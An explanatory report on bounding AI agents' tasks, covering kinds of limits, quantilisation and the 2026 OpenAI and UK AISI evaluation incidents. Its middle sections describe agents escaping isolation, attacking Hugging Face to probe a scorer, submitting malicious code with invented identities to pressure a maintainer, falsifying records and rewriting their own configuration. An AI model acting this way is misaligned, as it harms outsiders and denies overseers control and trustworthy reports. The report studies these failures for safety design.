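Suppose an agent runs a furniture workshop and has to make 100 chairs. The owner could limit the job in several ways, each of which leaves something open:

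| Limit on | Example | What the agent could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Make 100 chairs | Spend any amount on making sure there are 100 |
| Time | Stop at 5 pm on Friday | Cause lasting damage before Friday |
| Resources | Spend at most €5,000 | Use a neighbour's timber, which costs it nothing |
| Scope | Use only this workshop and its tools | Fill the street with fumes |
| Effects | Change nothing outside the workshop except by delivering chairs | Read the neighbours' private files |

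A limit on scope restricts what an agent may use, and a limit on effects restricts what may be different afterwards. The agent that caused the fumes stayed within its scope, while reading private files breaks a limit on scope without changing anything. Attainable utility preservation, the penalty researchers tried in SafeLife, is one way to limit effects without listing them all.

Where a limit is enforced also matters. A bank can refuse to pay out more than €5,000 whatever the agent does, but an instruction works only if the agent remembers and follows it. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026) describes a reported case in which an agent running on the OpenClaw software began deleting a user's emails. The user had told it to ask before acting, but the software lost that instruction when it condensed the agent's long history to save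 space. The user couldn't stop the agent remotely. An email account that required the user's approval for every deletion would have kept the limit in force.

### Why a finite quantity is not enough

Even a modest request, such as one for 100 chairs, may not limit an agent that maximises its chance of success, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained in *Superintelligence* (2014). The agent can never be completely certain that it has finished, because it may have miscounted or one of the chairs may have a hidden crack.

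Suppose that the agent has a 1% doubt after making the last chair, and that each check halves the doubt. After $n$ checks, the chance of failure is

$$0.01 \times 2^{-n},$$

which never reaches zero. The tenth check still removes about 0.001 percentage points of doubt. If nothing else matters to the agent, that is reason enough to do it, and then to build better measuring instruments and guard the chairs against thieves. The same applies to the drives described at the start of the report. A ceiling on the total reward doesn't stop an agent from working ever harder for the last fraction of it.

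Penalizing the agent for effort helps. If the penalty for each check equals a 0.01-percentage-point loss in the chance of success, the agent stops after six checks, because a seventh would raise that chance by only 0.008 points. But the penalty covers only what the designer thought to include. If the agent can run checks on someone else's computers without a penalty, it has no reason to stop.

The designer could instead tell the agent to accept any plan that is good enough, say one with at least a 99% chance of success. Ordinary carpentry might have a 99.2% chance, and taking over the region's timber supply a 99.999% chance. Both plans pass, and the rule doesn't favour the first. If the saw breaks and ordinary carpentry drops to 90%, only extreme plans may still pass. An agent with a threshold therefore also needs permission to report that it can't do the job.

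### Choosing at random among good plans

In 2016, the AI researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a different rule, called quantilisation. It starts from a base distribution over possible actions, such as how likely a competent person doing the job would be to take each one. The agent ranks the actions by how well it expects them to turn out and keeps the best ones, whose probabilities add up to a fraction $q$. It then picks one of those at random, in proportion to their original probabilities.

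No action can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was for the person. For any cost $c$ that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{agent}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{person}}[c].$$

The designer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful, only that the person would seldom take them.

For example, suppose a person is equally likely to choose any of 1,000 plans, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. One plan would cause a disaster with 1,000 units of harm and the others would cause none, so the expected harm from the person's choice is 1 unit. In the worst case, the disastrous plan also has the highest score, perhaps because it works by fooling whoever does the scoring.

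| How the agent chooses | Average score | Chance of disaster | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the person would | 50 | 0.1% | 1 |
| From the best 10% | 95 | 1% | 10 |
| From the best 1% | 99.5 | 10% | 100 |
| Always the best plan | 100 | 100% | 1,000 |

Choosing from the best 10% of plans scores 5 points lower than always taking the best plan, but it cuts the expected cost by 99%.

The guarantee weakens with repetition. An agent with a 1% chance of disaster on each job has a 63% chance of at least one disaster in 100 independent jobs. The rule also requires a reasonably safe base distribution, which is hard to obtain for situations that no person has faced. It also limits invention, which is reassuring in a furniture workshop but less so in a laboratory where people hope to find something new. If people take an action once in a million times, an agent that chooses from the best 10%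 takes it at most once in 100,000.

### Two evaluations that exceeded their limits

In July 2026, AI agents in two cybersecurity evaluations attacked people or organisations unrelated to their tasks. OpenAI ran one evaluation, and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran the other. Every agent in both evaluations had a narrow task.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each assigned to exploit a weakness in a particular piece of software. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although they recognised that this was outside their assigned tasks.

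Many of these agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake. They had found a way to produce the required answers without solving the tasks, but they believed the automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR knows, OpenAI had never set up the check they expected, so they could have submitted their answers and passed.

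These agents behaved much like the one that keeps checking its 100 chairs. Each needed only one answer and already had it, but took extreme measures to make sure it would count. The parallel isn't exact, because these agents were trying to get credit for work they hadn't done and so had more to be unsure about than an honest agent would.

In the UK AISI test, agents had to retrieve one protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

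UK AISI concludes the agent did these things to complete its task. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards, but it hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed within the intended scope. But the agent behaved the same way in other runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation.

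Both evaluations therefore limited the quantity, to one solved task or one piece of data. They limited scope and effects much less well. OpenAI relied on a barrier between agents that didn't hold, and UK AISI didn't state the rule about outsiders. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the common failure was that the agents "weren't being monitored". Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI didn't know about the attack while it was happening. UK AISI's general security monitoring did catch unusual traffic, and staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the first unsanctioned actions had taken place three days earlier.

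The incidents also show how an agent can influence later runs after its own has ended. One agent in the UK AISI test left public messages with instructions for reusing accounts it had created, and agents in later runs found and used them, a small case of ecological inheritance. Ending a run stopped the agent but didn't erase what it had left on the internet, and resetting the simulated network couldn't have erased it either.

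Most runs stayed within their limits, including 112 of the 122 at UK AISI. Neither evaluation had a comparison group of agents with unbounded tasks, so we can't determine from the incidents how much the narrow assignments reduced the danger. The incidents do show that a narrow assignment isn't enough by itself. The problem grows with the number of agents. If one agent in 1,000 exceeds its limits, a company that launches 20,000 should expect about 20 to do so. In OpenAI's case, the agents that exceeded their limits found one another.

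### Whether agents recognise their limits

An agent might exceed a limit because it misunderstands its situation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026*, looked into this by rerunning the UK AISI test in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

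So giving an agent better information about what is real might not be enough, because it could answer a question about its situation correctly and still fail to act on that answer. Anthropic found related problems when it investigated other security incidents involving its models, including a willingness to take harmful actions "in the narrow pursuit of a task". A narrow task may even contribute to such behaviour if the agent treats everything outside the task as unimportant, much as SafeLife's agents cut through green patterns that didn't affect their score.

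UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, which includes respecting limits. It also says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Monitoring must not depend on the model behaving as expected either, because METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, although all the falsifications it saw were small.

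### What developers specify

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, includes rules about scope (OpenAI, 2025). Under the October 2025 version, an assistant should work out which of its actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, ask when it needs to, control side effects, and stay within bounds.

The Model Spec calls for an agreed scope of autonomy when an assistant works on its own. The scope covers which smaller goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, including the time and money spent, and when it has to stop and ask. Every scope also needs a shutdown timer or an equivalent, and when the time runs out, the assistant stops unless someone renews its permission. These rules cover most of the limits in the chair example. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that users often give incomplete instructions,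 and that agents should fill in the details while carefully controlling their effects on the real world.

Anthropic's constitution, which it published in January 2026 and uses in training, relies more on judgement than on an agreed list. Under it, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining human oversight and be especially cautious about destructive actions, since the moment before one is usually the best time to pause for confirmation. When Claude meets an obstacle, it should be wary of concluding that the situation isn't real or that a safeguard doesn't apply, and it may simply report that it can't do the task as specified.

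That passage describes almost exactly what went wrong in the UK AISI test six months later. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models, so it may not have applied fully to Mythos 5. Even so, the episode shows the difference between specifying a limit and enforcing it. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has a companion report on agents that includes principles an operator can enforce from outside, such as least privilege (giving an agent only the access its task requires) and interruptibility (being able to stop it).

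### The case for safety before deployment

Limits are harder to write for an open-ended agent because nobody knows in advance what it will do. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* argued in 2025 that such systems pose distinct risks to alignment, predictability and control. Sheth and colleagues' 2026 paper develops this argument and concludes that safety has to come before deployment.

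Their central point is that a safety check can expire. They write $A_t$ for whatever the system produces at time $t$, $h$ for the harm it causes, and $M_t$ for what an observer has learned by then. The estimated risk of a product $A$ is

$$R_t(A) = \mathbb{E}[h(A) \mid M_t],$$

and the observer accepts $A$ if this is no more than some threshold $\epsilon$. The check fails over time if one product meets the threshold and a later one exceeds it.

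As written, the formula uses the observer's estimate at time $t$ for both products, so it describes the less worrying case, where the observer can already foresee that the later product will be dangerous. The harder problem, which the paper discusses in words, is a later product that looks safe at time $t$ but isn't. Sheth and colleagues mention a report of an OpenClaw agent that scheduled a nightly job to add new instructions to its own configuration file. People noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. A test on the first day would have examined the agent before those instructions changed it.

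Sheth and colleagues therefore recommend checking such systems continuously, and they suggest several ways to constrain what a system explores. One is to limit how much each new version may differ from the last. This gives people time to examine each step, but it doesn't limit the total change. If each version may differ from the previous one by one unit, the hundredth new version may differ from the original by 100 units. Another is to keep the system within a fixed distance of behaviour already known to be safe. This limits the total change, but it also rules out anything good that lies further away.

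They also argue that improving any two of speed, novelty and safety necessarily worsens the third. They don't measure this, and it can't be true of every system, because many are so badly designed that all three could be improved at once. The trade-off is more plausible for a system that already does as well as it can.

The paper isn't entirely consistent about whether development should wait. At one point it says that people must address the risks "before further development", but later it says that development shouldn't be broadly constrained. The later position is easier to defend, because researchers can't study how open-ended agents fail without building some.

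### What tight limits give up

*What If AI Never Stops Learning?*, a summary from ELLIS Institute Tübingen, the institute of one of the paper's authors, acknowledges that tight constraints may limit the creativity that makes open-ended AI valuable. Cao and Yang (2026) argue in *Beyond Fixed Representations* that the deepest discoveries introduce new concepts, such as negative numbers or entropy, and that a system with a fixed goal and a fixed test of success may discard such a concept before anyone can see its value.

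One of their conditions for a useful concept is that it shortens descriptions by more than the length of its own definition. Suppose a concept takes 50 symbols to define and shortens the description of each problem it applies to by 10. Over three problems it adds a net 20 symbols, so an agent whose task ended there would discard it, even though it would save a net 150 over 20 problems.

Cao and Yang add that the usual test may be unable to detect the benefit, because the problems a concept helps to solve may not exist until people have the concept. They think open-ended AI may need populations of explorers that keep apparently useless ideas long enough to find out whether they are useful.

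These arguments rest more on the history of science than on experiments with AI. Cao and Yang themselves observe that AI discovery has advanced fastest where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, so a fixed test leaves room for a great deal of discovery. Their argument also concerns limits on an agent's goals and evaluation. It gives little reason to oppose limits on the agent's effects, since the people who invented negative numbers didn't need access to anyone else's property. Limits on effects conflict more with discovery in medicine or materials science, where ideas eventually have to be tested in the real world.

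Sheth and colleagues argue that coordination isn't evidence of safety, in reply to researchers who hope that open-ended agents will regulate themselves because cooperation often emerges among them. OpenAI's agents, for example, cooperated with one another while they attacked an outside company. They divided up the work and developed rules for vetoing or stopping one another's projects, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group.

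### Matching the limits to the job

For a one-off job, such as making the chairs or fixing a fault in a program, a designer can use every kind of limit, because the job's needs are fairly clear in advance. The agent can stop when it reaches the set quantity or the deadline. Giving it access to only the tools and accounts it needs does more to protect everyone else. The agent should also be able to report failure without penalty, and someone should check that the job is possible. UK AISI now plans to confirm that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable by the intended route.

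A maintenance task, such as keeping a catalogue accurate or a building warm, has no final quantity and continues for as long as people want the service. Requiring that the temperature never leave the permitted range would bring back the problem of endless checking, so the instructions should tolerate occasional lapses. The decay equation suggests how much work to allow, since the agent only has to replace what decays. If 2% of a catalogue's 10,000 accurate records go out of date every day, keeping it accurate takes about 200 corrections a day. A daily cap of 300 leaves some room for bad days. If the agent tries to make 5,000 in a day, it has either met an emergency or started doing something else, and in both cases a person should check before it continues. Permission should also expire every month unless someone renews it, so that the agent doesn't run for years after everyone has forgotten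 it.

Open-ended research is the hardest case because nobody knows in advance what the result should be or how long it will take. Sheth and colleagues cite FunSearch, a program that needed about a million iterations to discover a useful new way to pack items into bins. A fixed limit of 100,000 iterations would have stopped it a tenth of the way there. Funding the search in stages would avoid this, as long as reviewers don't insist on results at each stage. If Cao and Yang are right, reviewers often can't tell yet whether an idea is valuable, but they can tell whether the agent has stayed within its permitted resources and effects.

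How strict those limits should be depends on what could go wrong. Sheth and colleagues would allow more freedom in art and games than in robotics or drug discovery. For example, an agent that designs molecules could explore freely inside a simulation, while a person decides which molecules a laboratory makes. The operators could also reset the simulation regularly but let the agent keep its notes. They would then have to inspect the notes, since Zhao and colleagues found that even records of harmless work can make an agent more willing to carry out harmful requests.
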